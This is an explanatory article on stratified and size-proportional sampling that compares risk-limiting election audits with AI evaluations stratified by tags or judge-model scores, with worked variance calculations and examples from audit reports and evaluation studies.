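# Stratified sampling in election audits and in AI evaluations whose stratum labels may be wrong

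## The estimation problem in audits and in AI evaluations

In stratified sampling, an investigator divides a population into non-overlapping groups, or strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. When the groups differ in what the investigator wants to measure, this method can estimate a rate with fewer observations than an ordinary random sample would need for the same precision. A related method, sampling in proportion to size, gives large items a better chance of selection than small ones. Before sampling starts, the investigator must know every item's group for the first method and its size for the second.

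Election officials get that information from their own records of where the paper ballots are stored and how the voting machines read them. Teams that evaluate AI systems often get it from another AI model, which sorts test questions by topic or difficulty, or predicts how a person would judge each answer. Officials have procedures for checking their records, but a model can mislabel a good share of the items without anyone noticing, and it is then much less obvious how much of the saving remains.

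Election audits and AI evaluations share the same estimation problem. Each has a fixed population of N items, such as ballot cards in sealed boxes or a model's responses to a set of test questions. An item's outcome is 1 if it has the property of interest (a vote for a certain candidate, a correct answer, a harmful reply) and 0 if it does not. The goal is to estimate the rate p, the average of the N outcomes. A person has to look at each item to determine its outcome, which takes time and money. Checking all N items would give p exactly, but few can afford to do so.

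### Simple random sampling

The plainest design is simple random sampling: draw n items in such a way that every set of n items has the same chance of selection. The share of sampled items with outcome 1 is the estimate of p. Another draw would have given a slightly different estimate. The standard error measures how different, as the standard deviation of the estimate over all the samples that the procedure could have drawn. For a rate it is very nearly

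SE = √[ (1 − n/N) × p(1 − p) / n ]

Suppose a pool holds 10,000 responses, about 20% of them harmful, and a team wants its estimate to land within 3 percentage points of the truth in 95% of draws. The team then needs 1.96 standard errors to equal 0.03. Without the factor 1 − n/N, n = 1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.03², or 683 human labels. Including the factor lowers this to 640, because a sample without repeats uses up part of a finite pool. Halving the target to 1.5 points would quadruple the uncorrected figure of 683.

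Population size affects precision only through the sampling fraction, n/N. Reaching the same precision takes 407 labels for a pool of 1,000 responses and 683 for a pool of ten million.

### What an election audit checks

An election with paper ballots leaves two kinds of evidence, the ballots themselves and the reported results, which machines produce by scanning the ballots and adding up the votes. A software bug, a badly configured scanner or deliberate tampering could make the two disagree. A risk-limiting audit checks the ballots and has a guaranteed minimum chance of correcting the result if the reported winner did not win. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) defines the risk limit as the largest chance that the audit stops short of a full hand count when the reported result is wrong. At a 5% risk limit, the audit has at least a 95% chance of correcting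 a wrong result. People sometimes confuse the risk limit with the probability that the final result is wrong, which also depends on how often reported results are wrong to begin with.

Sampling relies on three records. The first is the ballot card, a single sheet of paper that serves as the sampling unit. Under the Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024), a ballot printed on two sheets counts as two cards. The second is the ballot manifest, which lists where the cards are and how many each batch holds. In one of Lindeman and Stark's examples, the first batch holds 230 ballots and the second 312, so the random number 254 selects the 24th ballot in batch 2. Colorado requires each county to keep its manifest independent of the voting system, so that a fault in the machines does not affect the list auditors sample from. The third is the cast vote record, which is the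 voting system's reading of one card. Some voting systems cannot export these records in a form that auditors can match to the paper.

The Texas Secretary of State's *Planning for Risk-Limiting Audits* (2026), a set of training slides for county officials, describes the procedure. The county writes and uploads its manifest, software uses the manifest to produce a list of random ballots, and the county retrieves those ballots and counts them by hand. A risk calculation then determines whether to stop or draw again. Texas began its first statewide risk-limiting audit in November 2026, on a US Senate race with a reported lead of about 12 percentage points. Sixteen states already use the method, according to state officials cited in Radcliffe's *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (2026).

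An audit's precision depends on the number of ballots drawn, not on the fraction of votes examined, as explained above. This answers an objection from Lara Logan, a former CBS correspondent whom Radcliffe quotes, that such an audit "only looks at a fraction of the votes". Lindeman and Stark calculate that about 97 ballots would have been enough, at a 10% risk limit, to confirm the 2008 presidential result in California, where voters cast 13.7 million ballots and the winner had 61.1%. Logan also wanted a check of whether the voters were eligible, which is a fair point because counting the paper ballots cannot show that.

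### Testing who won and estimating a rate

In the auditing literature, "outcome" usually means who won. Ottoboni, Stark and colleagues (2018) state in *Risk-Limiting Audits by Stratified Union-Intersection Tests of Elections (SUITE)* that it does not mean the vote totals. An audit tests the hypothesis that the reported winner lost. It can reject that hypothesis without a good estimate of any candidate's share of the vote, whereas an AI evaluation needs a good estimate of the share it is measuring.

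A small audit shows how much the two tasks can differ. Boulder County's *2026 Primary Post-Election Risk-Limiting Audit (RLA)* (2026) records that officials in the Colorado county checked 289 of 100,423 ballot cards after the June 2026 primary, at a 3% risk limit, and found no discrepancies. One of the audited contests was a Republican congressional primary in which the leader was ahead in the county by 2,721 votes, or 2.7% of all cards. If officials had ignored the cast vote records and used the 289 cards as an ordinary sample of votes, they could have estimated that lead only to within about 4 percentage points either way, which is not precise enough to tell who was ahead.

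The audit succeeded because it compared each card with the machine's record of the same card. The diluted margin, m, is the winner's lead in votes divided by the number of cards from which auditors sample. One misread card can inflate the lead by at most two votes, which happens when the machine gives the winner a vote that belonged to the loser. So if the reported winner really lost, at least a fraction m/2 of the cards must have wrong records. The chance that n random draws miss every one of them is at most (1 − m/2)ⁿ. This bound falls to 10% when n is about 4.6/m. Lindeman and Stark use the slightly larger 4.8/m in a rule that also covers samples with errors. At a 5% margin, their rule allows the audit to stop after 96 cards if none has an error, and each one-vote error in the winner's favour adds 28 cards.

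Auditors call this a comparison audit. Where no usable cast vote records exist, they can run a ballot-polling audit, in which they check only whether the winner's share of the votes on the sampled cards is convincing. The table compares the two methods, using Lindeman and Stark's figures and rule for a 10% risk limit. It assumes two candidates, a valid vote on every card and, for the comparison audit, a sample without discrepancies.

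| Winner's true share | Diluted margin | Cards expected, ballot polling | Cards needed, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 120 | 24 |
| 55% | 10% | 480 | 48 |
| 52% | 4% | 3,860 | 120 |

Halving the margin roughly doubles the sample needed for a comparison audit and quadruples the sample needed for ballot polling. Stark's *Overstatement-Net-Equivalent Risk-Limiting Audit* describes this pattern as general and, for a 5% margin and a 5% risk limit, gives sample sizes of about 125 cards for comparison and about 2,300 for ballot polling. Official sample-size estimates also depend on the margin. In a list of contests for audit from the Colorado Secretary of State, two Republican primaries covered the same 1,073,075 cast vote records at the same 3% risk limit. The estimated sample was 195 cards for the governor's race, which had a diluted margin of 3.74%, and 95 cards for the secretary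 of state's race, which had a diluted margin of 7.68%, without anyone choosing a precision for either.

The number of cards an audit needs depends on the margin of the whole contest. In the 2026 Democratic primary for US Senate, Julie Gonzales led in Adams County by 221 votes, a diluted margin of 0.23%, while John Hickenlooper led in Boulder. By the proportions in Colorado's list, a contest with a margin that small would need more than 3,000 cards, but the audit report from Adams County (2026) lists 191 cards out of 95,537. The audit did not need to establish who led in Adams, because the nomination depended on the statewide count.

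The variance ratio is the natural measure of what a better design saves in an evaluation, but it cannot simply be converted into a percentage of ballot cards saved in an audit. The ratio is the variance of the estimate (the square of its standard error) under the better design, divided by its variance under simple random sampling with the same number of labels. Variance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, so a ratio of 0.8 means that the better design reaches the same precision as simple random sampling with about a fifth fewer labels. Lower variance also helps in a ballot-polling audit, but the number of cards saved depends on the margin and on the test that the auditors use, and tests for stratified samples have their own difficulties. In a comparison audit with accurate records, every difference between paper and record is zero, so stratification has no variance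 to remove, and the sample size depends only on the margin and the risk limit.

### What an AI evaluation has to work with

An AI evaluation begins with an evaluation pool, a fixed set of test items and the tested model's responses to them. Some items have human labels, which are people's judgements of the outcomes. The team also has cheaper information for every item: tags, which give its topic, task type or difficulty level, and judge scores, which are another model's numerical predictions of the outcome.

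Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) study this situation in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*. They took datasets in which people had already labelled every item, hid the labels, and revealed them only for the limited number of items each sampling method selected, so they could compare every estimate with the true average over the pool. In three of the datasets, with 648, 2,870 and 2,017 items, the outcome is which of two responses people preferred. The fourth, AttributedQA, has 1,000 answers from each of 19 question-answering systems, and the outcome is whether the cited evidence supports the answer. For the preference data, a judge model gives probabilities that a designated response wins, ties or loses, and the score is the win probability plus half the tie probability. Because judge models can favour a response for its position, they scored each pair in both orders and averaged the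 results.

Their main experiments used labels for a quarter of each pool, or 250 of 1,000 for one AttributedQA system. Under simple random sampling, the standard error is at most 2.7 percentage points by the formula above, which gives a 95% margin of at most a little over 5 points each way. That is uncomfortably wide for a team that wants to rank 19 systems, so people understandably look to the judge scores for help.

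Judge scores, like cast vote records, provide a machine reading of every item, but they can be much less accurate. Boulder's auditors found no mismatches in 289 cards. Liu and colleagues report that one AttributedQA system's highest judge scores were close to 1, but people found only 77% of the answers with those scores to be supported by the evidence.

Audits and evaluations also differ in what the population represents. In an election audit, the stored ballot cards are the entire population of interest. An evaluation pool is usually a stand-in for future use of the model, but sampling theory only covers the step from the labelled items to the pool. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), an evaluation of how well language models spot illicit transactions, limits its confidence intervals to five fixed sets of predictions and excludes future runs of the models and new populations.

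### Three things that "mislabelled" can mean

When part of an evaluation pool is described as mislabelled or badly labelled, it may have any of three defects. For example, if a model answered a question about the safe dose of a medicine, perhaps nobody has judged the answer yet, a reviewer marked it correct when it was wrong, or the reviewer was right but the pool's index lists the question under cooking.

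Most items have no observed outcome, because the purpose of sampling is to avoid labelling everything. The labels alone establish little about the unlabelled items. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes this point by separating what observed labels establish from what random sampling adds. If 128 of 640 labelled responses in a pool of 10,000 are harmful, the rate in the pool could logically be anything from 1.3% to 94.9%, depending on the other 9,360. Random selection justifies the much narrower estimate of 20%, give or take 3 points. That justification no longer holds if outcomes are missing for another reason, such as reviewers skipping the long answers.

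A wrong outcome label is an error in the costly human check, and buying more labels of the same quality does not remove it. Election law includes safeguards against such errors. In Colorado, for example, audit boards interpret each card using an official guide to voter intent and must record when they cannot agree. The audited ballots must also be the ones that voters marked. Lindeman and Stark write that without convincing evidence that nobody has altered, added or lost ballots, an audit "might be mere theater". In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the target is the average of the released human labels, including any mistakes, so a method can score perfectly by reproducing those mistakes.

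A wrong tag puts an item in the wrong stratum but doesn't change the item's outcome. With suitable weighting, it need not bias the estimate, though it can reduce the benefit of stratifying. The closest equivalent in an audit is a manifest that gives the wrong number of cards for a batch. This can do more harm, because the manifest determines each card's chance of selection. Lindeman and Stark warn that the true risk limit may then differ from the stated one, and they recommend counting the cards in the sampled batches. Colorado also requires counties to verify that the number of cast vote records equals the number of cards in the manifest.

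A misleading judge score can cause either a wrong stratum label or a wrong outcome, depending on how the team uses it. If the team uses the score only to sort responses into strata, the response gets a wrong label, but a person still decides its outcome if it is sampled. If the team saves money by counting the judge's verdict as though a person had given it, the recorded outcome is wrong.

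## Calculating the saving when the strata are known

Suppose for now that every tag is right. An evaluation pool holds coding tasks, and a task has outcome 1 if the tested model failed it. By their tags, half of the tasks are easy, 30% are medium and 20% are hard. The model fails 5% of the easy tasks, 30% of the medium ones and 80% of the hard ones, so its overall failure rate is

p = 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.275

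A team can find the shares by counting tags. It would not know the failure rates before buying labels, but the example assumes values for them so that we can calculate what each design would cost.

The team wants a 95% interval of plus or minus 2 percentage points, so the variance of the estimate must be (0.02/1.96)², or 1/9,604. The variance under each design below is A/n, where n is the number of human labels and A depends on the design, so each design needs 9,604 × A labels. For simple random sampling, A is p(1 − p) = 0.275 × 0.725 = 0.199375, which gives 1,915 labels. Unless stated otherwise, the figures in this section treat the pool as very large and leave out the factor 1 − n/N.

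### The stratified estimate and its variance

Let W_h be the share of the pool in stratum h, and p_h the failure rate there. The team draws a simple random sample of n_h items from each stratum, separately from the others, and finds the sample failure rate p̂_h. It then weights each of these rates by the stratum's share of the pool:

p̂_st = Σ W_h × p̂_h

In the standard textbook treatment, Cochran (1977), in *Sampling Techniques*, proves that this estimate is unbiased however the team divides its labels, provided every stratum gets some. Each p̂_h is right on average and the weights are fixed numbers, so the weighted sum is right on average too. Its variance is

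V(p̂_st) = Σ W_h² × p_h(1 − p_h) / n_h

The weights appear squared because multiplying a random quantity by W_h multiplies its variance by W_h². There are no cross terms, because the draws in different strata are independent. (The exact formula also has a factor 1 − n_h/N_h for each stratum, and N_h/(N_h − 1), where N_h is the number of items in it. Both are close to 1 unless the sample takes a good part of the stratum or the stratum is tiny.)

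This formula includes only the variation within strata. If the model passed every easy task and failed every hard one, those two strata would contribute no error, despite their different pass rates.

### What proportional allocation removes

The variance of the whole pool splits into a part within the strata and a part between them:

p(1 − p) = Σ W_h × p_h(1 − p_h) + Σ W_h × (p_h − p)²

To check this, multiply out both sums. Since Σ W_h × p_h = p, the within part is p − Σ W_h × p_h² and the between part is Σ W_h × p_h² − p². They add up to p − p², which is p(1 − p). For the coding tasks:

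| Stratum | Share | Failure rate | p_h(1 − p_h) | Within part | Between part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.02375 | 0.02531 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.2100 | 0.06300 | 0.00019 |
| Hard | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.1600 | 0.03200 | 0.05513 |
| Sum | 1.0 | | | 0.11875 | 0.08063 |

Under proportional allocation each stratum gets n_h = n × W_h labels. Putting this into the variance formula cancels one of the two factors W_h and leaves

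V = (1/n) × Σ W_h × p_h(1 − p_h)

which is the within part divided by n. The between part, about 40% of the total here, has gone. The team needs 9,604 × 0.11875, or about 1,140 labels: 570 easy tasks, 342 medium and 228 hard. The variance ratio is 0.11875/0.199375 = 0.596.

The saving comes from removing the error caused by a sample's mix of easy, medium and hard tasks. A simple random sample of 1,140 tasks contains 228 hard ones on average, with a standard deviation of about 13. Suppose a sample has 540 easy tasks, 350 medium and 250 hard, and the failure rate within each group is exactly right. It then contains 27 + 105 + 200 = 332 failures, and the estimate is 29.1% instead of 27.5%. All of that error comes from the mix, which proportional allocation fixes in advance.

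### Neyman allocation

Proportional allocation needs no guess about the failure rates, but another allocation can give a lower variance with the same number of labels. The standard deviation of outcomes in stratum h is S_h = √(p_h(1 − p_h)), and one more label in that stratum lowers the variance by about W_h² × S_h² / n_h². Under proportional allocation, n_h = n × W_h, so the reduction is S_h²/n². An extra label on a medium task (S² = 0.21) therefore lowers the variance by more than four times as much as one on an easy task (S² = 0.0475). The team can keep lowering the variance by moving labels from easy tasks to medium ones until an extra label has the same effect in every stratum, which happens when n_h is proportional to W_h × S_h.

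Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after Neyman's *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934). Tschuprow had published the equations in 1923, according to Deming's *Some Stratified Sampling Plans in Replicated Designs* (1959), but apparently never used them.

A short proof that no other split does better uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For any positive sample sizes n_h that add up to n,

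(Σ W_h² × S_h² / n_h) × (Σ n_h) ≥ (Σ W_h × S_h)²

and the two sides are equal only when n_h is proportional to W_h × S_h. The first bracket is the variance and the second is n, so the smallest possible variance is (Σ W_h × S_h)²/n.

The standard deviations for the easy, medium and hard tasks are 0.2179, 0.4583 and 0.4. Multiplying each by its stratum's share of the pool gives 0.1090, 0.1375 and 0.0800, which add up to 0.3264. Squaring the sum gives 0.1066, and multiplying that by 9,604 gives about 1,024 labels. Easy tasks get 0.1090/0.3264 of them, or 33%, although they make up half of the pool.

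| Design | A (variance × n) | Labels | Easy / medium / hard | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | 0.1994 | 1,915 | left to chance | 1 |
| Proportional allocation | 0.1188 | 1,140 | 570 / 342 / 228 | 0.596 |
| Neyman allocation | 0.1066 | 1,024 | 342 / 431 / 251 | 0.535 |

In a pool of only 10,000 tasks, the finite-population factor lowers the three totals to about 1,607, 1,024 and 919. Proportional allocation then saves 36% of the labels instead of 40%, because the factor reduces the total for simple random sampling the most.

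The plain average of all the labels equals the weighted estimate under proportional allocation, but not under Neyman allocation. Under Neyman allocation, the 1,024 labels would contain about 347 failures, so averaging them would give 33.9% for a pool whose true rate is 27.5%.

Neyman allocation can also assign a stratum more places in the sample than it has items. *Sampling techniques and naturalistic driving study designs* (Commandeur, 2012) works through a survey of 1,190 inland shipping companies, of which 60 own five or more ships and vary enormously in turnover. For a sample of 300, Neyman allocation assigns 93 places to these 60 companies. The remedy is to sample all 60, which then contribute no sampling error, and to allocate the remaining 240 places among the other strata by the same rule. The variance is still less than a quarter of what proportional allocation would give. The same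 problem can arise in an evaluation pool when a small stratum has very mixed outcomes, particularly if the label budget is large compared with the pool.

### When some labels cost more

Labels often differ in price. Perhaps any programmer can judge an easy or medium task, but a hard one takes a specialist and costs four times as much. Let c_h be the cost of one label in stratum h. The team now wants the lowest total cost, Σ c_h × n_h, that reaches the target variance, and the same inequality gives the answer:

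(Σ W_h² × S_h² / n_h) × (Σ c_h × n_h) ≥ (Σ W_h × S_h × √c_h)²

with equality when n_h is proportional to W_h × S_h / √c_h. Because of the square root, a fourfold price halves a stratum's allocation relative to the others. Overheads that do not depend on the number of labels, such as writing the instructions, leave the split unchanged.

If an easy or medium label costs 1 unit and a hard one 4, the sum on the right is 0.1090 + 0.1375 + 0.1600 = 0.4064, and the cheapest design costs 9,604 × 0.4064², or about 1,587 units. It uses 425 easy, 537 medium and 156 hard tasks. Ordinary Neyman allocation uses 94 fewer labels but costs more, at 342 + 431 + 4 × 251 = 1,777 units. Proportional allocation would cost 1,824. At these prices, ordinary Neyman allocation is hardly better than proportional allocation because it puts extra labels on the hard tasks, which need the specialist.

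### Why the failure rates must lie far apart

In the coding example, which is a favourable one, two strata of equal size have failure rates of 60% and 80%. The overall rate is 70%, so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Each stratum's rate differs from the overall rate by 0.1, so the variance between strata is 0.1² = 0.01. Proportional allocation therefore reduces the number of labels needed by 0.01/0.21, or about 5%. For an interval of plus or minus 2 points, that number falls from 2,017 to 1,921. Neyman allocation would save about 20 more labels.

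The between part of the variance depends on the square of the gap between the strata's rates, so a small gap saves few labels. For two equal strata whose rates lie the same distance either side of 50%, the proportion of labels saved is the square of the gap. A gap of 20 points saves 4% and a gap of 50 points saves 25%. Halving the number of labels would take a gap of about 71 points, with rates of roughly 15% and 85%. Commandeur gives similar figures for three equal strata with the middle one at 50%. By those figures, outer rates of 40% and 60% save about 3% of the labels, 30% and 70% save 11%, 20% and 80% save 24%, and 10% and 90% save 43%.

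The fraction saved by proportional allocation equals the share of the variance in outcomes that the strata explain, known in regression as R². The saving is large only if the strata come close to predicting individual outcomes. Each outcome is either 0 or 1, so a stratum with a 60% failure rate contains failures and passes in nearly even numbers, and knowing that an item is in that stratum does little to predict whether it fails.

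Stratification can save more when the quantity measured for each item has no upper limit than in a count of failures, where each item counts for at most 1. Cochran estimates the total 1930 population of 64 American cities from a sample of 24, after putting the 16 cities that were largest in 1920 in one stratum and the other 48 in another. Proportional allocation cuts the variance by 66%, and taking 12 cities from each stratum cuts it by 80%. The savings are this large because a few very large cities account for much of the variation, and the 1920 figures are enough to identify them.

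Even so, some evaluations achieve large savings. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) estimated an image classifier's accuracy on many datasets, using ten strata based on predictions of whether it would classify each image correctly. The gain in precision ranged from about tenfold on some datasets to none on others. On one dataset without a gain, the predictions for correctly and incorrectly classified images mostly overlapped.

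Neyman allocation gives a lower variance than proportional allocation, by (1/n) × Σ W_h × (S_h − S̄)², where S̄ is the weighted average of the standard deviations. *Stratification*, an online course chapter, gives this formula and describes the gain as generally small. For the coding tasks, proportional allocation removes 0.0806/n and Neyman allocation removes a further 0.0122/n. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome is 0.5 at a rate of 50% and still 0.4 at 20% or 80%, so strata with quite different rates can have similar standard deviations. Commandeur gives an example with two equal strata, one with a rate of 50%. Neyman allocation lowers the variance by only 1.2% if the other stratum's rate is 20%, by 6% if it is 10%, and by 13% if it is 5%.

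Rare failures are the important exception. Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 1% of prompts overall: 0.1% of ordinary prompts, which make up nine tenths of the pool, and 9.1% of risky ones. Proportional allocation reduces the variance by just 7%, because the two rates are only 9 percentage points apart, even though one is 91 times the other. But the standard deviations are 0.03 and 0.29, so Neyman allocation would divide the labels about evenly between the two kinds of prompt and reduce the variance by 67%. This assumes that the team knows the standard deviations, and a wrong guess about the ordinary prompts could make the estimate much less precise.

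Two recent experiments measured how much Neyman allocation adds when its inputs are correct. Every outcome in their pools was known, so the allocation could be calculated from the true standard deviations. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, divided 3,000 academic questions into five strata according to how much a smaller model's answers varied across ten attempts at each question. Averaged over five label budgets, the variance ratio was 0.914 with proportional allocation and 0.828 with Neyman allocation. Half of the saving came from replacing proportional with Neyman allocation, which is more than the usual rule of thumb suggests. This is probably because one stratum held the questions on which the smaller model always gave the same answer, and outcomes there hardly varied. The figures are somewhat noisy. At 100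 labels, Neyman allocation did 5 points worse than an approximation to it, which is hard to explain except by chance in the simulation, since Neyman allocation is optimal in theory.

The other experiment is the study of judge scores by Liu, Zou and colleagues. For one of their preference datasets, already divided into strata by judge score, the best possible allocation would have reduced the error variance by 11% compared with proportional allocation, which is close to the 10% in the coding example.

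### Stratifying after the sample is drawn

A team may draw a simple random sample before it realises that tags would help, or it may be able to tag only the items it has drawn. It can still use post-stratification, which means sorting the sampled items into strata and applying the weights W_h. In the unlucky sample of 1,140 tasks above, the plain average was 29.1%. Weighting the three sample rates by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 brings the estimate back to exactly 27.5%.

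Once the numbers of easy, medium and hard tasks in the sample are known, the estimate behaves like one from a stratified sample with those numbers, as *Stratified Permutational Berry–Esseen Bounds and Their Applications to Statistics* (2025) explains. It is unbiased given those numbers, provided that no stratum is empty. The loss compared with stratifying beforehand is that the numbers will not be exactly proportional. To a good approximation, this adds

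(1/n²) × Σ (1 − W_h) × p_h(1 − p_h)

to the variance. For the coding tasks the sum is 0.5 × 0.0475 + 0.7 × 0.21 + 0.8 × 0.16 = 0.29875. Dividing this by the within part, 0.11875, gives the loss in labels, which is about 2.5 whatever the sample size. The team would need 1,143 labels instead of 1,140. In general, if outcomes vary about equally in all strata, post-stratification costs roughly one label fewer than the number of strata. With 50 labels and three strata this is a loss of about 5%, but with 50 labels and 20 strata the approximation breaks down, because some strata would probably have no labels at all.

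In large samples, post-stratification saves nearly as much as proportional allocation. *Endogenous post-stratification in surveys* (2008) gives its large-sample variance as only the within-stratum part, which is lower than the variance of the plain average unless all the strata have the same mean. The variance is the same even when a model fitted to the sample determines the boundaries between strata.

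Post-stratification cannot send more labels to the strata that need them. A simple random sample of harmful and harmless replies will still be nine tenths ordinary prompts, so it cannot achieve the 67% saving from Neyman allocation. In an intermediate plan, one of several that Deming compares, the team draws items at random, tags each one when it is drawn, and labels it only if its stratum's quota is not yet full. To fill the Neyman quotas for the coding tasks (342, 431 and 251), the team would have to tag about 1,440 items but would label only 1,024. This makes sense when tags cost something but much less than labels. All of these plans require the true shares W_h, though, and if nobody has tagged the whole pool, the team must get them from elsewhere or estimate them from a larger preliminary sample.

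### When correct strata make the estimate worse

Correct tags do not guarantee a saving, and there are two ways in which they can raise the variance.

The more common one comes from how the sample is allocated among the strata. Evaluators who want a result for every topic often take the same number of items from each, which ensures some precision for the small topics. Equal numbers do no harm in the coding example, where the Neyman shares are fairly even. But if all three strata had a failure rate of 27.5%, equal numbers would give a variance 3 × (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) = 1.14 times that of simple random sampling, so the team would need 14% more labels for the same overall precision.

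The other is more surprising because it can happen even under proportional allocation. *Why stratification may hurt, & how much* (Klaassen and Lenstra, 2008) studies sampling without replacement from strata that all have the same rate. With proportional allocation, the variance is at least (N − 1)/(N − m) times that of simple random sampling, where m is the number of strata. It equals this bound when the strata are also the same size.

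An extreme case shows why stratifying can increase the variance. Suppose 20 items form ten pairs, each with one failure and one pass, and we sample one item at random from each pair. Each draw independently has a 50% chance of being a failure, as in sampling with replacement. A simple random sample of ten from the 20 has a lower variance, because each failure drawn leaves fewer failures among the remaining items, so later draws tend to balance earlier ones. Stratifying by pair removes this balancing effect, and the variance is 19/10 = 1.9 times that of the simple random sample.

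The effect is usually negligible in practice. For ten equal strata in a pool of 10,000, the ratio is 9,999/9,990, an increase of 0.09%. Klaassen and Lenstra also show that, for equal strata, one extra label per stratum always offsets it. They report that Cochran dismissed the possibility as "an academic curiosity", while another statistician found it "quite conceivable".

For stratification to hurt, the strata must also be unusually similar. With equal strata and proportional allocation, stratification helps as long as the between part is more than (m − 1)/(N − 1) of the total variance, which is the proportion to expect if items were assigned to strata at random. So strata unrelated to the outcome neither help nor hurt on average. Liu, Zou and colleagues checked this by shuffling the judge scores before forming ten strata, and found an average error close to that without strata.

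The danger is greatest when strata are small and numerous. A team that combines 20 topics with five difficulty levels in a pool of 1,000 items has 100 strata of about ten items each. If the failure rate were the same in all of them, the variance would rise by 11%. The team would also need at least 100 labels, because the sample must include at least one item from every stratum. Merging strata that the team expects to have similar failure rates avoids most of both problems and reduces the saving only slightly.

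## Sampling in proportion to size

Stratification gives every item in a stratum the same chance of selection. But precincts, bank accounts and chat transcripts can differ in size by a factor of ten or more, and then it may be better to make each item's chance proportional to its size. Financial auditors do this when they sample accounts in proportion to book value.

### Dividing by the selection probability

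Let x_i be the known size of unit i, X the sum of all the sizes, and y_i the quantity that the investigator wants to count, such as a candidate's votes in a precinct. The investigator makes n draws. Each draw selects unit i with probability p_i = x_i/X, and the same unit can come up more than once. The estimate of the total, Y, is

Ŷ = (1/n) × Σ y_i / p_i

where the sum runs over the draws. Dividing by p_i compensates for the better chances of the large units. On a single draw, unit i contributes y_i/p_i with probability p_i, which averages out at y_i, and over all units these averages add up to Y. The argument works for any probabilities as long as none is zero, so a poor measure of size does not bias the estimate, though it can make it very imprecise.

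If no unit can be drawn twice, the estimate is the sum of y_i/π_i over the sampled units, where π_i is the chance that unit i is included in the sample. The weight 1/π_i is the number of units that unit i represents. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026) used such weights to check a model's labels on passages from company filings. In a pilot of 2,000 passages, people checked 120 of the 223 that the model had marked positive and 59 of the 1,740 that had received no positive vote from it. Within the pilot, each checked passage represents 1.9 passages in the first group and 29.5 in the second. One missed positive among the 59 would therefore add about 30 to the estimated total.

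With replacement, the variance of the estimate is

V(Ŷ) = (1/n) × Σ p_i × (y_i/p_i − Y)²

with the sum now over all units. Suppose that y_i were exactly c times x_i in every unit. Then y_i/p_i = cX = Y whichever unit came up, and the variance would be zero. Nobody can arrange this without knowing every y_i already, but a good prediction of y_i gets part of the way. Shekhar and Xu (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, let predictions of each transaction's misstatement set the selection probabilities if they are accurate enough. Otherwise the predictions enter as a correction, which the method learns to ignore if they prove uninformative.

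### Five precincts

The table shows a hypothetical contest with 2,000 cards in five precincts. The last two columns give the estimate of the candidate's total vote after drawing one precinct, first with each precinct's chance of being drawn proportional to its number of cards, and then with equal chances.

| Precinct | Cards | Votes for the candidate | Chance per draw | Estimate, by size | Estimate, equal chances |
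|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 520 | 0.500 | 1,040 | 2,600 |
| B | 600 | 330 | 0.300 | 1,100 | 1,650 |
| C | 200 | 90 | 0.100 | 900 | 450 |
| D | 150 | 84 | 0.075 | 1,120 | 420 |
| E | 50 | 26 | 0.025 | 1,040 | 130 |

The estimates from both designs average 1,050 votes, which is the correct figure. Their standard deviation is 58 votes when the chances of selection are proportional to size and 934 votes when the chances are equal.

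That comparison overstates the advantage of drawing by size, because an investigator who draws precincts with equal chances can still use the card counts afterwards, by multiplying the candidate's share in the drawn precinct by 2,000. This ratio estimate has a small bias (10 votes here) and a typical error of 78 votes. Drawing by size also selects bigger precincts, with 712.5 cards on average instead of 400, so the two approaches are about equally accurate per card counted. Drawing by size is clearly better when each draw takes the same work whatever the size of the unit, or when the auditor is worried about a few large units.

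A unit is dangerous when its listed size is small but its value is large. Suppose the sizes in the table are last year's turnout, and a new housing estate in precinct E now gives the candidate 400 votes there instead of 26. The true total is 1,424. A single draw of E gives an estimate of 400/0.025 = 16,000, while a draw of any other precinct gives at most 1,120. A sample of ten draws misses E 78% of the time. When it does, the estimate is typically about 370 votes too low, but the draws agree so closely that the apparent standard error is about 19 votes.

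Stratifying by size is less exposed to this problem. In the example, A and B form one stratum, the other three precincts form another, and we draw one precinct from each with equal chances. The table gives the standard deviation of the estimated total for this design and for two draws with replacement under the other designs, without the ratio adjustment.

| Design | Sizes accurate | Precinct E much larger than listed |
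|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | 661 | 610 |
| In proportion to listed size | 41 | 1,651 |
| One from each size stratum | 209 | 482 |

Stratifying by size uses only the rough order of the sizes. This wastes information when the sizes are accurate, because A and B get the same chance of selection although A is much larger. But it limits the damage when sizes are wrong, because no precinct in the second stratum can have a weight above 3, whereas E's weight was 20 when the chances followed size. With many narrow size strata, the two methods become similar if the spread of the counts is proportional to unit size, because Neyman allocation then samples each stratum at a rate roughly proportional to size.

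### Drawing a batch and then one card

Election auditors use size in two quite different ways. The first is a way of drawing single cards when the cards are in boxes. The auditors draw a box with probability x_i/X and then one of its x_i cards at random, so the chance of any given card is

(x_i/X) × (1/x_i) = 1/X

Every card in the contest has the same chance of being drawn, so repeating the draw independently gives a simple random sample with replacement. With a ballot manifest, auditors can choose both the box and the card with one random number, as in Lindeman and Stark's example. If they gave every box the same chance instead, a card in precinct E would be 20 times as likely to be drawn as one in precinct A. Choosing boxes in proportion to size does not improve on the precision or the risk calculation of an ordinary sample of cards.

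Finding a card by its position means counting, which is tedious in a box of several hundred. Sridhar and Rivest's *k-Cut* still uses the manifest-based draw to set how many cards to take from each box, but selects each one by cutting the stack six times, like a deck of cards, and taking the top card. They estimate that this is quicker than counting whenever the ballot is more than about 37 places down. From 1,680 cuts of a 150-ballot stack, they calculate that lowering the risk limit by one percentage point compensates for the slightly unequal chances of selection in samples of up to 1,000 cards. Sridhar and Rivest made all the cuts themselves, and people who cut differently might need more cuts.

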